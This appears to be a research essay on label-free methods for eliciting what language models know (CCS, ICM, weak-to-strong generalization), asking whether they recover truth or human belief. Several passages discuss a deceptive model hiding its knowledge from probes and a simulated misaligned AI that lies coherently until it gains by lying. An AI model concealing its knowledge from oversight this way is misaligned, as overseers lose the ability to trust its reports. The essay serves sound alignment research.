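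One reader of the post wondered whether the model would represent truth or only what the best, generally accurate authors would say. For most questions the two are equally useful. A feature for what those authors would say might also work well on questions they had never considered, but it would repeat the mistakes they share. Burns agreed that a model probably represents what such authors would say by default in many settings, but thought that representing truth would improve its predictions in at least some, such as his example of the prompt with superhuman answers. If the reader is right, a method could do very well on unanswered questions and still have found a feature that fails where accurate authors share a mistake.

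### Christiano's reply and the odds

Paul Christiano, one of the three researchers behind *Eliciting latent knowledge*, replied in the comments. He accepted the first step of the argument, and also the second under the right reading of "represent." He wrote that what matters is how simple it is to decode the truth from the model's activations compared with how simple it is to "use your knowledge to give the answer that minimizes the loss."

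A probe trained on human labels minimises its loss by giving the answers a labeller would give. CCS can minimise its loss with any consistent and confident set of answers, as Farquhar and colleagues proved. If the model represents truth along a single direction, a probe can read it with one weighted sum, which Christiano thinks is much simpler than almost any way of cheating. In that case a probe trained with labels would probably find it too. He therefore considers whether to use labels less important than how simply the model represents truth.

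A model can represent truth in a way that no linear probe can read. Suppose that two independent features $a$ and $b$ are each $+1$ or $-1$ equally often, and that a statement is true exactly when they match, so its truth is $t = ab$. A later layer can combine the two features and use the result, so the model represents the truth in the sense that Burns's second step requires. But $t \times a = a^2b = b$, which averages zero, and $t \times b$ averages zero for the same reason, so no weighted sum of $a$ and $b$ correlates with the truth.

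Burns replied that CCS doesn't have to use a linear probe. A small neural network could compute $ab$, and in his preliminary experiments such probes performed about as well as linear ones, though less reliably. But a more flexible probe can also compute more of the wrong answers that fit the loss, so using one doesn't settle Christiano's question.

Christiano and Burns both thought the hopeful answer more likely than not. Christiano put the chance that "report the truth" is simpler than "minimize loss" at better than even, "at least for some time past human level". Burns put his own hypothesis at about 75–80% and guessed that Christiano might be at 60%.

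These numbers are for slightly different claims. Burns said that most of his probability came from the possibility that the model could be easily modified. Taken literally, that leaves less than 40% for the claim that GPT-n would represent superhuman truth without modification. Christiano's figure is about how easily truth can be decoded and doesn't explicitly include modifications. So Burns may have been no more optimistic than Christiano about an unmodified model.

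The experiments available at the time could do little to settle this. Christiano found it unsurprising that a model would cleanly represent something close to its own output, so he wanted to see how far CCS improved on asking the model. He estimated that it closed about half of the gap between asking and a probe trained on labels. By the averages that Burns and colleagues report, CCS closed 40% of the gap when measured from the models' raw answers, which were right 62.8% of the time, and 24% when measured from the answers corrected for bias. Christiano added that the labels probably also teach a probe what the task is, which makes the gap hard to interpret. Burns himself wrote that the results don't show that future models will represent truth in a simple way where people don't know the answer.

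Burns also asked whether anything makes truth different from sentiment, which models already represent simply. One plausible difference is that sentiment affects the text more often. It helps a model predict almost every review, while the truth of a statement that nobody can judge affects what people write much less often, for instance when later events reveal it. Computing that truth for every statement would therefore improve a model's predictions less.

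### What the CCS loss does without a human rival

If the model does represent the answer in a readable form, CCS has an advantage on unanswered questions that it doesn't have on shared mistakes. The table gives the loss for one question of each kind. The true answer to both is "Yes."

| Question | Feature | $p^+$ | $p^-$ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswered question | Truth | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
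| Unanswered question | Human belief | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Shared mistake | Truth | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shared mistake | Human belief | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The difference comes entirely from the confidence term, so each question that no human has answered counts against human belief, but adding more shared mistakes to the training questions doesn't help CCS choose the truth.

A few unanswered questions may not be enough, though. Suppose that the truth feature is faint, so that a probe on it gives only 0.8 and 0.2, for a loss of 0.04 on every question. A probe on human belief gives 0.95 and 0.05 where people have a view, for a loss of 0.0025, and 0.5 and 0.5 where they don't. If a fraction $u$ of the questions is unanswered, its average loss is

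$$0.0025\,(1-u) + 0.25\,u$$

This exceeds 0.04 once $u$ is above about 15%. With fewer unanswered questions than that, human belief has the lower loss. Burns and colleagues train CCS ten times and keep the probe with the lowest loss, so even a small difference in average loss could decide which feature they select.

The figure of 0.25 also holds only if the probe's weighted sum is exactly zero on an unanswered question. Suppose the weighted sum for human belief is 3 on a settled question and 0.3 on an unanswered one, because people lean very slightly one way. (The opposite answers get −3 and −0.3.) The loss on the unanswered question is then 0.18. If training makes all the weights ten times larger, that question's weighted sum becomes 3, the probabilities become 0.95 and 0.05, and the loss falls to 0.002. The slight lean now looks like near certainty, although the probe's direction hasn't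 changed. Larger weights lower the CCS loss, so the advantage of truth over human belief can disappear unless something limits the weights.

### The "I don't know" test

Burns also wanted to use unanswered questions after the search. Suppose a method has found two candidates, one for what the model believes and one for what a human would say, but nobody knows which is which. The researcher tests both on questions that only a superhuman model could answer. The candidate for human belief should give answers near 50/50, meaning "I don't know", while the candidate for the model's belief should give a confident "True" or "False", so the researcher keeps the confident one. Burns credits the idea to Beth Barnes.

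A commenter objected that people can be confidently wrong, for instance when someone has deceived them. Burns replied that the researcher can choose questions on which people have no real opinion. The commenter accepted that this "might just work".

On this reply, unanswered questions can help with shared mistakes. The researcher could use questions about untested drugs to find the feature that represents the model's own view, then use that feature to check whether the diamond is still in the vault. This works only if the feature tracks the truth on both kinds of question.

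The way the researcher measures confidence also matters. As the example with the larger weights shows, a probability near 0 or 1 may reflect only the size of the weights. It would be safer to compare the strength of a feature's reading on unanswered questions with its strength on settled ones. In the earlier example with two features, in which human belief was 1.2 times as strong as truth, the first principal component read 1.561 on the questions people got right and 0.669, or 43% as much, on those they had no view on. The figure would be 100% for a pure truth feature and zero for pure human belief. A researcher who required only a clear answer would accept this component, a blend of truth and human belief that gets every shared mistake wrong. Requiring equal strength would exclude the blend, but might also exclude the real truth feature, since a model is probably less sure of hard questions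 than of easy ones.

### How the test can fail

People often guess confidently about things they can't know. Suppose that nearly everyone who writes about a new drug before its first large trial works for the company developing it or has invested in it. A feature that tracks what people write might give an 85% chance that the drug beats a placebo. The CCS loss would be 0.0225, instead of the 0.25 it would be at 50%, and the answer looks confident enough to pass the test.

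An even split can be misleading too. If half of the writers are sure that the drug works and the other half are sure that it doesn't, human belief is 50/50 overall, but the model may have a separate feature for each camp, and both features would pass.

The model can also extend human opinion to questions that nobody has considered. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a hypothetical model that always gives the answer its questioner is most likely to believe. When asked for an important superintelligent insight, the model replies that the questioner's outgroup causes all problems. The questioner had no view on what the insight would be, but the model could still predict what they would accept.

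The same thing could happen with a question that sounds neutral. Suppose chemists have made a new sweetener, botanists have extracted another from a newly discovered plant, and nobody has tested either. Is the plant extract safer? Many people would still choose the one from the plant. A model that has learned this habit can confidently predict their answer, so the human-belief feature passes the test on a question that no one has asked.

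Other confident features need not follow what most people think. An astrologer in a novel will say without hesitation whether a couple will still be married in ten years. If the model represents this character's answers, the feature for them is consistent under negation and confident where ordinary people are unsure. It passes the test as easily as a feature that tracks the truth, even if the astrologer's answers are no better than chance. Farquhar and colleagues expect future label-free methods to still have trouble distinguishing a model's knowledge from a simulated character's.

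This is a problem for one of Burns's own suggestions, which is to prompt the model to expect a truthful superhuman speaker. Such a prompt may lead the model to work out the truth, but the model may also base the speaker on the oracles and supercomputers of fiction. The feature that the prompt brings out could then represent what such a character would say rather than what is true.

Burns considered a harder version, in which the model also represents what a misaligned AI would say. Such an AI knows as much as the model does and is confident on every question, so the test can't exclude it. He proposed a second test. If a researcher has both the model's view and the misaligned AI's answers, the misaligned AI is lying on exactly the questions where the two disagree. Burns hoped that the simulated AI would have to lie deliberately, and so would internally represent when it was lying. The disagreements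 should then be easier to predict from the activations behind its answers than from those behind the honest ones. He described this as a rough sketch, and it works only if the model can't simulate a lie without representing it as one.

Finally, the model may not know the answer either. Half of a sample of radium-226 decays in about 1,600 years, so the right answer to "Will this radium atom decay within 1,600 years?" is a probability of 50%, however much one knows. The truth feature then has a loss of 0.25, the same as human belief. If the astrologer is among the candidates, the test selects it instead of the truth feature.

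Partial knowledge causes a milder version of the same problem. If the evidence supports a probability of 70%, a feature that outputs 70% has a loss of 0.09, while one that outputs 99% has a loss of 0.0001. Both the loss and the test favour overconfidence. The earlier calculation with a faint truth feature assumed that the model had the answer to every unanswered question. If it has the answers to only half of them and is at 50/50 on the rest, the share of unanswered questions needed to favour truth rises from about 15% to 26%.

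A model that knows the answer but doesn't compute it while reading the question would give the same result as one that doesn't know. One commenter worried that a deceptive model could do this on purpose, by producing only the activations that go with human beliefs. Burns's proposal assumes that the model isn't trying to hide its knowledge this way.

### What more unanswered questions would expose

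Using more questions reduces the effect of chance. Suppose the human-belief feature gives confident answers to 30% of the unanswered questions, because people guess, and the truth feature gives confident answers to 60%, because the model has learned that many answers. With ten questions, the researcher would expect three confident answers from the human-belief feature and six from the truth feature, but chance could easily reverse that order. With 200 questions, the expected numbers are 60 and 120, and a reversal is very unlikely.

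But more questions of the same kind don't change the percentages. If the model knew the answers to only 20% of the questions and people guessed confidently on 30%, a larger sample would make the researcher more certain of the wrong choice. Asking people first and dropping the questions on which they are confident would be better. This should expose a feature that follows human guesses, including those of two opposing camps if the researcher records how sure each person is. It also deals with most of the cases in which the model extends human opinion, because people asked about the two sweeteners would reveal their preference for the plant. But it can't show which questions the model knows the answers to. The only remedy for that is to cover many subjects and hope that the model understands some of them better than people do.

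None of this rules out the astrologer, since asking ordinary people doesn't reveal what a fictional character would say. A large set of questions might show that the astrologer's feature and the truth feature disagree half of the time, but we couldn't tell which to trust without knowing the correct answers. Checking whether a feature's answers are consistent with each other might catch a careless astrologer, but it is less likely to catch a misaligned AI, which could tell a coherent story.

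Some unanswered questions get answers later. Another reader of Burns's post suggested collecting scientific statements that are undecided but likely to be settled soon, and recording what CCS predicts for each. On 200 such statements, an astrologer who does no better than chance would get about 100 right, and a feature that tracks real knowledge should do clearly better. A score well above chance would be much stronger evidence of knowledge than confidence alone. It wouldn't fully solve the problem of the misaligned AI, which might answer truthfully until it had something to gain by lying.

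The test also wouldn't reveal that a feature represents what the best authors would say rather than what is true. Such a feature could be confident on new questions, and later results could confirm its answers nearly every time, so each additional question would make it look more like the truth. Its answers differ from the truth only when the best authors are wrong, and the researcher has deliberately left shared mistakes out of the test.

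One commenter proposed a rule that avoids having to choose. The researcher looks for any salient and consistent feature that separates a situation from ones that are obviously good, and treats the situation as bad if there is one. With the doctored footage, the human-belief feature indicates that the diamond is safe and the truth feature indicates that it's gone, so the rule raises the alarm. It also raises a false alarm whenever some other feature marks a harmless situation as bad, which could be most of the time if the model has enough features for unreliable views, such as an astrologer's. The rule gives no protection if the model represents only what the best authors would say and has no separate feature for the truth.

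## What the experiments show about each case

No one can identify a mistake that humans currently share, so researchers instead test methods on misconceptions that experts have corrected, opinions planted in a prompt, or models trained to make mistakes on purpose. Unanswered questions are easier to imitate, because a researcher can withhold a known answer from the participants. In any of these experiments, a good score is weak evidence that the method works unless the model also had a strong human-belief feature that the method could have picked up instead of the truth.

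### How internal coherence maximization chooses labels

Internal coherence maximization (ICM), the method from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, produces some of the best label-free results. It searches for a coherent set of labels, and the researcher then fine-tunes the model on them or puts them in its prompt.

Take a set $D$ of claims, each with a proposed label of "True" or "False". To score the set, ICM hides one label, shows the model all the other labelled claims, and records the probability that the model gives to the hidden label. It repeats this for every claim and adds up the logarithms. The result is the set's mutual predictability:

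$$\mathcal{P}(D) = \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{all the other labelled claims}\big)$$

Labels that follow a single idea the model understands, such as whether a solution is correct, score well because the other examples give the idea away. Unfortunately, so does labelling everything "True". ICM therefore also counts contradictions, $\mathcal{I}(D)$, such as two different answers to the same sum that are both labelled "True", and subtracts them:

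$$U(D) = \alpha\,\mathcal{P}(D) - \mathcal{I}(D)$$

The researchers start with $\alpha = 50$, which makes the penalty for contradictions rather weak. Raising the probability of one label from 0.90 to 0.95 adds $50 \times \ln(0.95/0.90) \approx 2.7$ points, while a contradictory pair subtracts only 2 (the sum counts it in both orders). This may be why maximising the score alone left many contradictions, and why the researchers added a step that repairs them directly.

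With 2,560 claims there are $2^{2560}$ ways to assign the labels, so ICM searches by trial and error. It starts with eight random labels. At each step it picks a claim, gives it the label the model rates more likely given the current labels, and repairs any contradictions. If the change raises the score, ICM keeps it. If the change lowers the score by $\delta$, ICM keeps it with probability $e^{-\delta/T}$, where $T$ starts at 10 and falls during the search. ICM keeps a 5-point drop with probability 61% at the first step and about 2% at the thousandth, so the search can recover from a bad start early on and rarely accepts large drops later.

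Starting ICM with entirely wrong labels lowered its accuracy on TruthfulQA only moderately. ICM avoids the missing-sign problem because its prompt has the model complete a sentence with "True" or "False", and the model has already learned what those words mean.

False labels can still score higher than true ones. Suppose a set has 100 claims, and the model predicts each hidden label with probability 0.90 when the labels follow the truth and 0.95 when they follow popular belief. If neither labelling contains a contradiction, the popular-belief labels score about 270 points higher. The paper presents mutual predictability as an answer to the objection by Farquhar and colleagues that many features pass a consistency check. It does rule out a great many of them, because a model can't predict the labels of an arbitrary answer key from examples, but a model trained on human text should be very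 good at predicting what people believe.

### Where ICM did well, and against what competition

On TruthfulQA, which covers mistakes that people have since corrected, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters reached 90.9% accuracy after fine-tuning on ICM's labels. Fine-tuning on the true labels gave 92.0%, and fine-tuning on labels from the commercial model GPT-4o gave 81.9%. The best CCS probe reached 63.0%, and prompting the model directly gave about 60%.

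ICM could have picked up popular myths here instead of the truth, but it mostly avoided them. As with any corrected mistake, though, it may have found what experts write rather than what is true. The model may also have seen the benchmark's answers in training. The researchers couldn't check this because they had no access to Llama's training text, but they argue that the poor result from prompting makes this possibility less worrying.

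In another task, Alpaca, the model chooses the more helpful and harmless of two responses, and the correct answer is the majority vote of four human labels. ICM reached 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for fine-tuning on labels from single annotators. This is useful, but it means that ICM predicted majority opinion better than fine-tuning on individual opinions did. The task fits none of the four kinds of question, and a method that found only the human-belief feature would do very well on it.

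The author-gender task is closer to an unanswered question. Each item pairs a blog post by a man with one by a woman, and the task is to say which is the man's. The bloggers had stated their gender, so an answer key exists. Five human annotators judged 100 of the test pairs with 60% accuracy. ICM reached 79.7%, and training on the true labels reached 80.5%.

ICM can't simply have reproduced the annotators' guesses. If people get 60 of 100 pairs right and ICM gets 80 right, ICM must be right on at least 20 of the 40 pairs that people got wrong, or half of their errors. With only 100 pairs, the true human accuracy could plausibly be as high as 70%, in which case ICM corrected at least a third of their errors.

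That result is better evidence than TruthfulQA that a label-free method can go beyond what people know. We learn less from it about human mistakes, because the annotators had to choose one post in every pair, even when they were unsure. A model probably has no strong feature for guesses that people would barely defend. One could test this by checking whether Llama can predict the annotators' choices and whether ICM's remaining errors match theirs.

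The poem task, in which ICM performed at chance, also lies outside the four kinds because its hidden rule was a private preference, but it is still a useful warning. ICM would have returned coherent labels for these poems too, presumably based on the model's own idea of good poetry, and a high score would not have revealed that the labels followed a different rule from the hidden one.

The researchers also used a version of ICM to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. This version labelled 5,000 pairs of responses by which was more helpful, harmless and honest, and those labels were used to train a reward model, which scores an assistant's answers during training. On average, the assistant matched one trained with production-grade human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and coding. This experiment also tests agreement with good human judgment, so it's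 a reason to take ICM seriously as a practical method but has little bearing on questions where human judgment fails.

One of the paper's control experiments is relevant to shared mistakes. The researchers compared ICM's labels with true labels that had been randomly corrupted to the same accuracy. Models did better with ICM's labels, and the researchers suspect this is because those labels fit the model's own understanding of the task. If so, ICM's remaining errors also reflect that understanding rather than chance, which would make them harder to spot from the labels alone.

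### When another feature is more salient

Canavan and colleagues built datasets in which the competition is stronger. They gave each method a pretrained model, unlabelled examples of a hard task, and in some cases labelled examples of a much easier one. They tested CCS, PCA and several kinds of prompting, but not ICM. The most similar method they tested was bootstrapped few-shot prompting, in which the model labels some examples, receives them with its labels in the next prompt, and repeats this several times. An earlier comparison had found that this produces labels about as accurate as ICM's with much less compute. Another method, easy-to-hard, trains a probe on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger and relies on the probe generalizing to the hard task.

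In their first test, the marked maths problems described earlier, the prompt said that the writer wasn't sure but that a professor had given a particular answer, which matched one of the two solutions at random. When the professor was wrong, this stood in for a shared mistake, because a respected person was confidently giving a wrong answer. But the professor was right only half the time. People are right much more often on real questions, which makes the truth harder to tell apart from human belief.

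Canavan and colleagues used features that come with the text itself in two further tasks. One task uses LIAR, a collection of statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Each statement has a label for whether it is factually correct and another, uncorrelated with the first, for its political stance. This task is closest to corrected mistakes, since fact-checkers have published the answers. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers agreed more with the political labels than with the factual ones, as they should. When the prompt asked whether the statement was correct, every method except ensembles of PCA probes still gave answers that agreed more with the political labels.

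This is quite a bad failure. Answering "True" to every left-wing statement and "False" to every right-wing one is roughly what a committed partisan would do, and a party's beliefs are a standard example of a truth-like feature. The researchers had explicitly asked for facts, but nearly every method returned something closer to party membership.

Civil Comments is a set of comments from a news site, labeled for several aspects of civility rather than for factual truth. The researchers asked about one aspect at a time. When they asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapped prompting gave answers that matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better. The task belongs to none of the four kinds, but it shows that a salient feature can displace what the prompt asks for even when the question isn't about truth. Bootstrapped prompting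 partly avoided this problem here but not on LIAR, which isn't enough evidence to conclude that prompt-based methods are generally safer than probes.

### Lopsided training sets

CCS and PCA assume that the right answers are a reasonable mix of "yes" and "no". A researcher can arrange this for questions with an answer key, but it's much harder for unanswered questions. If someone asks "Will this drug beat a placebo?" about 200 drugs, and 190 of them will fail, nobody knows at the time that the right answer is almost always "no".

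Canavan and colleagues tested this on computer commands as well as the maths solutions covered earlier. GPT-4o mini wrote most of the commands, which came in sequences of ten. Each sequence either did a set task honestly or secretly downloaded and ran dummy malware. The methods had to rank the safe sequences above the malicious ones. The training sets were 50%, 99% or 100% safe sequences.

On the two lopsided sets, only easy-to-hard got above an AUROC of 0.75 (chance is 0.5). It reached 0.87 with the larger Llama model (70 billion parameters). Easy-to-hard isn't trained on the lopsided sets, so the imbalance can't hurt it. With the smaller model (8 billion parameters), it reached only 0.67, although CCS reached 0.75 on a balanced set.

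The scores may be slightly inflated. A weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones, so a method could have gained some accuracy by detecting that model's style. The question also has a known answer, so the task tests a practical difficulty that arises with unanswered questions, but it doesn't include a question whose answer is unknown.

### Confidence where there is nothing to know

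Their last challenge mixes school maths with political claims about what should be done, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. The researchers edited the political claims so that none is objectively right or wrong. A good method should give the maths solutions very high or very low scores and the political claims scores near the middle.

They measured this with what they call relative confidence. If $G$ stands for a method's scores on the maths and $P$ for its scores on the political claims, with averages $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$, then

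$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}(G) + \tfrac12 \mathrm{Var}(P) + \tfrac14(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2}$$

Relative confidence is 50% when the maths and political scores are identical, and 80% when the political scores have the same average but are half as spread out. Some methods separated correct from incorrect maths with an AUROC above 0.8, but none of the label-free or easy-to-hard methods reached 60% on relative confidence. At 60%, if the averages were equal, the political scores would still be 82% as spread out as the maths scores.

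The formula doesn't distinguish between overconfidence about politics and separating the politics from the maths, though. A method that gave every political claim exactly the same score, 1.15 standard deviations from the maths average, would also get 60%. The score distributions show that bootstrapped prompting did well on the maths but was overconfident about politics, whereas CCS mainly separated the two subjects. The researchers admit that mixing the two is unrealistic and that the obvious difference between them caused some of the trouble.

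These claims differ from the unanswered questions discussed so far because they have no answer for the model to know. Bootstrapped prompting still gave confident answers to them. This matters for the "I don't know" test, in which confidence on unanswered questions counts as a sign of the model's own knowledge. People also disagree about these claims while feeling sure of their views, so the claims may be a real example of the problem with two confident camps.

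### Two attempted remedies

Canavan and colleagues tried two ways to make the methods more robust. One combines label-free and easy-to-hard training, so the probe minimises the CCS loss on the hard questions and a supervised loss on the easy ones. They hoped the unlabelled questions would draw the probe to features that matter for the task and the easy labels would exclude the irrelevant ones.

The other approach is to use 128 or 256 probes at once, which are either random directions or principal components. In one version, the researchers added the probes one by one and flipped a probe's sign if it disagreed with the existing group on most examples. In another version, which draws on both ideas, they weighted each probe by its AUROC on the easy questions, giving a probe with an AUROC of 0.9 about 55 times the weight of a probe at chance.

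The ensembles of PCA probes were the ones that favoured facts over politics on LIAR, which is some evidence for the idea. But neither remedy worked consistently, and no technique did reliably well on any of the challenges. Two further adjustments, rescaling the probes in an ensemble and normalising the activations in clusters, also failed on the maths task with the professor, and rescaling made the results worse.

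These remedies also seem unlikely to help with a shared mistake. People know which of two numbers is larger, so a probe for human belief and a probe for truth would both score close to 1.0 on the easy questions and get the same weight. Adding probes one by one has a similar weakness. If most of them track human belief, a probe for truth will usually agree with them and go unnoticed, and the majority will still determine the answer when they disagree.

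The researchers mainly warn about failures that nobody notices. People want label-free methods for tasks without an answer key, where a wrong answer looks the same as a right one.

### Models that had learned to make mistakes

The earliest large test of a systematic mistake used the quirky models mentioned earlier. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight language models separately on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 quirky models. All eight were small by current standards (410 million to 12 billion parameters). Each quirky model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to follow a false rule when it contained "Bob". Under Bob's rules, for example, a sum is right if its first digit is one too high, and a city is the capital of its region if it has the most inhabitants.

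These stand in for corrected mistakes. Each model learned both the error and the truth, with a name to show which was which.

The researchers measured how far a probe got from Bob's answers to Alice's, on Bob's hardest questions:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{AUROC of the probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

A probe trained on Bob's false labels sets the floor, with an average of 0.53, and a probe trained on the true labels in Alice's contexts sets the ceiling, with an average of 0.87. The best method, a supervised probe on contrast pairs, was trained only on Alice's easy questions and still recovered 75% of the gap between floor and ceiling. CCS and PCA, trained on the same questions without the labels, each recovered 54%.

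Then the researchers trained CCS and PCA on all the questions, Alice's and Bob's, easy and hard. This is how people would want to use a label-free method, because it doesn't require knowing which answers to trust. CCS dropped to 15% and PCA to 36%, which correspond to AUROCs of about 0.58 and 0.65. Mallen and colleagues conclude that the two methods get no direct benefit from being label-free.

A likely reason is that the model's output agrees with the truth on Alice's easy questions, so there is no false rule to find instead. Choosing those questions for training doesn't require labels for individual answers, but it does require knowing that Alice can be trusted on them. Part of the 54% therefore depends on information that people lack when they share a mistake, because they have no source they know to be right about it.

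The wording of the prompts also strongly affected CCS. With Mistral 7B, one of the models, CCS recovered 67% of the gap when all the prompts used a single template, but none of it when the prompts mixed ten or more templates. Ending each of the varied prompts with the same question, about whether the statement was factually correct, raised recovery to 52%. The supervised probe on contrast pairs dropped only from 87% to 83% when the templates were mixed.

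Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect when a model's answer shouldn't be trusted, without recovering the right one. They recorded the probe outputs from every layer on Alice's easy questions, then flagged any question whose outputs looked unusual by comparison. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95. The approach might work for the doctored footage of the diamond, because tampering changes how the camera normally produces its picture. It seems much less promising for a mistake that runs through all human writing, because the model would process the mistake like any other accepted claim and the probe outputs wouldn't look unusual.

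### Two gaps between experiments and future models

The next experiments do use labels, but the labels come from a supervisor that makes mistakes. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used a small model to stand in for the fallible human and a large one for the superhuman AI. They fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a model of roughly GPT-2's ability. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap between the small model's accuracy and the accuracy GPT-4 could reach with true labels. Adding a loss term that reinforces GPT-4's own confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. The experiments don't directly test any of the four kinds of question, because the mistakes come from a weak model and the researchers know the answers.

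The researchers name two ways in which this setup may be too easy, and the two correspond closely to shared mistakes and unanswered questions.

Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, although the training pushed them all to copy. This is encouraging for weak models as supervisors, but it may be quite misleading about human supervisors. Future models will probably be good enough at predicting people to act as human simulators, whereas GPT-4 had never learned to predict the errors of a small language model.

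Burns and colleagues began to address this gap by constructing errors that the strong model could imitate perfectly and comparing them with random noise. The strong model improved more on its supervisor when the errors were harder to imitate, though the confidence term could help even with errors that were easy to imitate. Krestnikov has since found much the same contrast in models that learn from scratch. The professor in Canavan and colleagues' maths problems is closer to the worry about people, because models are trained on human text, in which people often defer to professors. These results all support the original concern, but none of them tests a false belief that the model has learned from its training text as a whole.

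The second gap is that the GPT-4 models' training text probably contained the tasks in some form, including examples of people answering them well, whereas superhuman knowledge may never appear in any text. A model might learn such knowledge only indirectly, which could make it harder to elicit.

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues tested this with images. Their strong students used DINO, a family of vision models that learn from pictures without labels. The supervisor, a much older image classifier called AlexNet, labelled 40,000 images from the ImageNet collection. The researchers then trained a linear probe on DINO's activations to match those labels.

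| DINO model | AlexNet's accuracy | Probe trained on AlexNet's labels | Probe trained on true labels | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 58% |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 42% |

DINO was trained without category labels, so the probes drew on knowledge that no one had explicitly taught it. In that respect, the test resembles a question that no human has answered. But people can easily see whether a picture shows a dog, and the categories are human ones that match visible differences between images. The probes also missed more of the better model's knowledge than of the weaker model's. Two models are too few to show a trend, but this isn't what we would hope to see as models improve.

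In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied what pretraining contributes by examining hundreds of checkpoints (copies of a model saved during pretraining) from two families of language models, Pythia and OLMo. Early checkpoints didn't outperform their weak supervisors. The ability to do so appeared later, in a fairly abrupt transition, and correlated with how far the model represented concepts as directions in its activations.

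Their theory describes a simplified model that learns one direction. Let $w$ be the direction the student has learned, $v$ the true one, and $\mathcal{L}$ the student's average error measured against the weak supervisor's labels. Once pretraining has brought $w$ close enough to $v$,

$$\langle \nabla \mathcal{L}(w),\, w - v\rangle \;\ge\; \mu\,\lVert w - v\rVert^2 - \phi\,\lVert w - v\rVert$$

where $\mu$ measures how strongly the problem pulls the student towards the truth and $\phi$ limits how far the supervisor's errors can pull it away. The right-hand side is positive only while $\lVert w - v\rVert > \phi/\mu$. So training is sure to pull the student towards the truth until it comes within $\phi/\mu$, and after that there's no guarantee of further progress. The supervisor's systematic errors set the limit, and more training on the same labels doesn't remove it.

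This helps explain why pretraining matters, but it doesn't close the second gap. A later checkpoint has both better concepts and more answers from its training text, and we can't tell from the transition alone which made the difference. Yao and colleagues study a weak model's mistakes, so their results aren't about any of the four kinds of question either.

### Removing an unwanted direction

If a competing feature misleads a probe, one could try finding and removing it. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) do this in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* for a much less harmful competing feature, the instructions for how a model should phrase its answer.

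The experiments begin with a readout, a linear probe trained to classify whether a proposed answer is correct. Its AUROC is 0.815 when the question is "Is the proposed answer correct?" and falls to 0.650 when the question uses "incorrect" instead, although the proposed answer is the same.

To repair it, they give the model the same input under two different instructions and subtract one set of activations from the other. Since only the instruction has changed, the difference should mostly reflect the instruction. Over many inputs, the differences concentrate in a few directions, typically about eight. If the columns of a matrix $E$ hold these directions and $w$ is the readout, the repaired readout is

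$$w' = (I - EE^\top)\,w$$

which is $w$ with everything along those directions removed. With the changed question it reaches 0.802. The researchers hadn't used that question to find the directions. On safety judgments the repair raises the AUROC from 0.480 to 0.891, and on judgments of whether one sentence follows from another, from 0.504 to 0.827. Removing the same number of random directions doesn't have this effect.

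The directions in $E$ are label-free, but the readout is fitted to benchmark labels. Jang and colleagues also fitted a readout to the model's own ordinary "Yes" and "No" answers, which takes no true labels. On inputs where the negated question led the model to contradict its earlier judgment, the repaired version of this readout still predicted that earlier judgment with an AUROC of 0.953. But such a readout recovers what the model would normally say, including any human mistake it would normally repeat. The test questions have known answers and no competing human mistake, so they fall outside the four kinds.

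These experiments don't test removing human belief in the same way. That would take pairs of prompts that keep the question fixed and change what people believe about it. It would work in the earlier example with two features, where PCA found the direction $(0.669,\ 0.743)$, a blend of truth and human belief that got 100 shared mistakes wrong. Removing the human-belief direction $(0, 1)$ leaves $(0.669,\ 0)$, which gets all 1,000 questions right. The answers would stay correct even if the estimate of the human-belief direction were off by almost 40 degrees.

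The direction that represents human belief is hard to find in a real model. A prompt can state that most people think knuckle-cracking is harmless, but the model may represent this as just another claim in the text, like Alice's opinion of a film. The belief it absorbed from millions of documents could be represented elsewhere and remain unchanged. And if the model stores truth and human belief partly along the same directions, removing one damages the other. Researchers could first try the removal on mistakes that people have since corrected, where they could use the known answers to check whether the model still represents the truth.

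The table lists the experiments by the kind of question they test.

| Study | Kind of question | Result | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, TruthfulQA | Corrected mistake | 90.9%, against 92.0% with true labels | Mistakes that experts share |
| *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, author gender | Close to an unanswered question | 79.7%, against 60% for people | Confident human errors |
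| *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, poems | None of the four; a private preference | Chance | Facts that the model knows but represents faintly |
| Canavan and colleagues, maths with a professor's opinion | Stand-in for a shared mistake | Most methods lost over 10 points | Beliefs absorbed in training that are usually right |
| Canavan and colleagues, LIAR | Closest to a corrected mistake | Only PCA ensembles followed facts more than politics | Errors that both political sides share |
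| Canavan and colleagues, Civil Comments | None of the four | All but bootstrapped prompting followed toxicity at least as much as explicitness | Any question of fact |
| Canavan and colleagues, lopsided command sets | None of the four; the answers are known | At most 0.75 AUROC, except 0.87 for easy-to-hard | Lopsided sets of real unanswered questions |
| Canavan and colleagues, maths mixed with political claims | None of the four; the political claims have no true answer | Relative confidence below 60% | Factual questions beyond the model's knowledge |
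| Mallen and colleagues | Stand-in for a corrected mistake | CCS and PCA recovered 54% of the gap from trusted easy questions, 15% and 36% from all questions | Mistakes with no truthful context to learn from |
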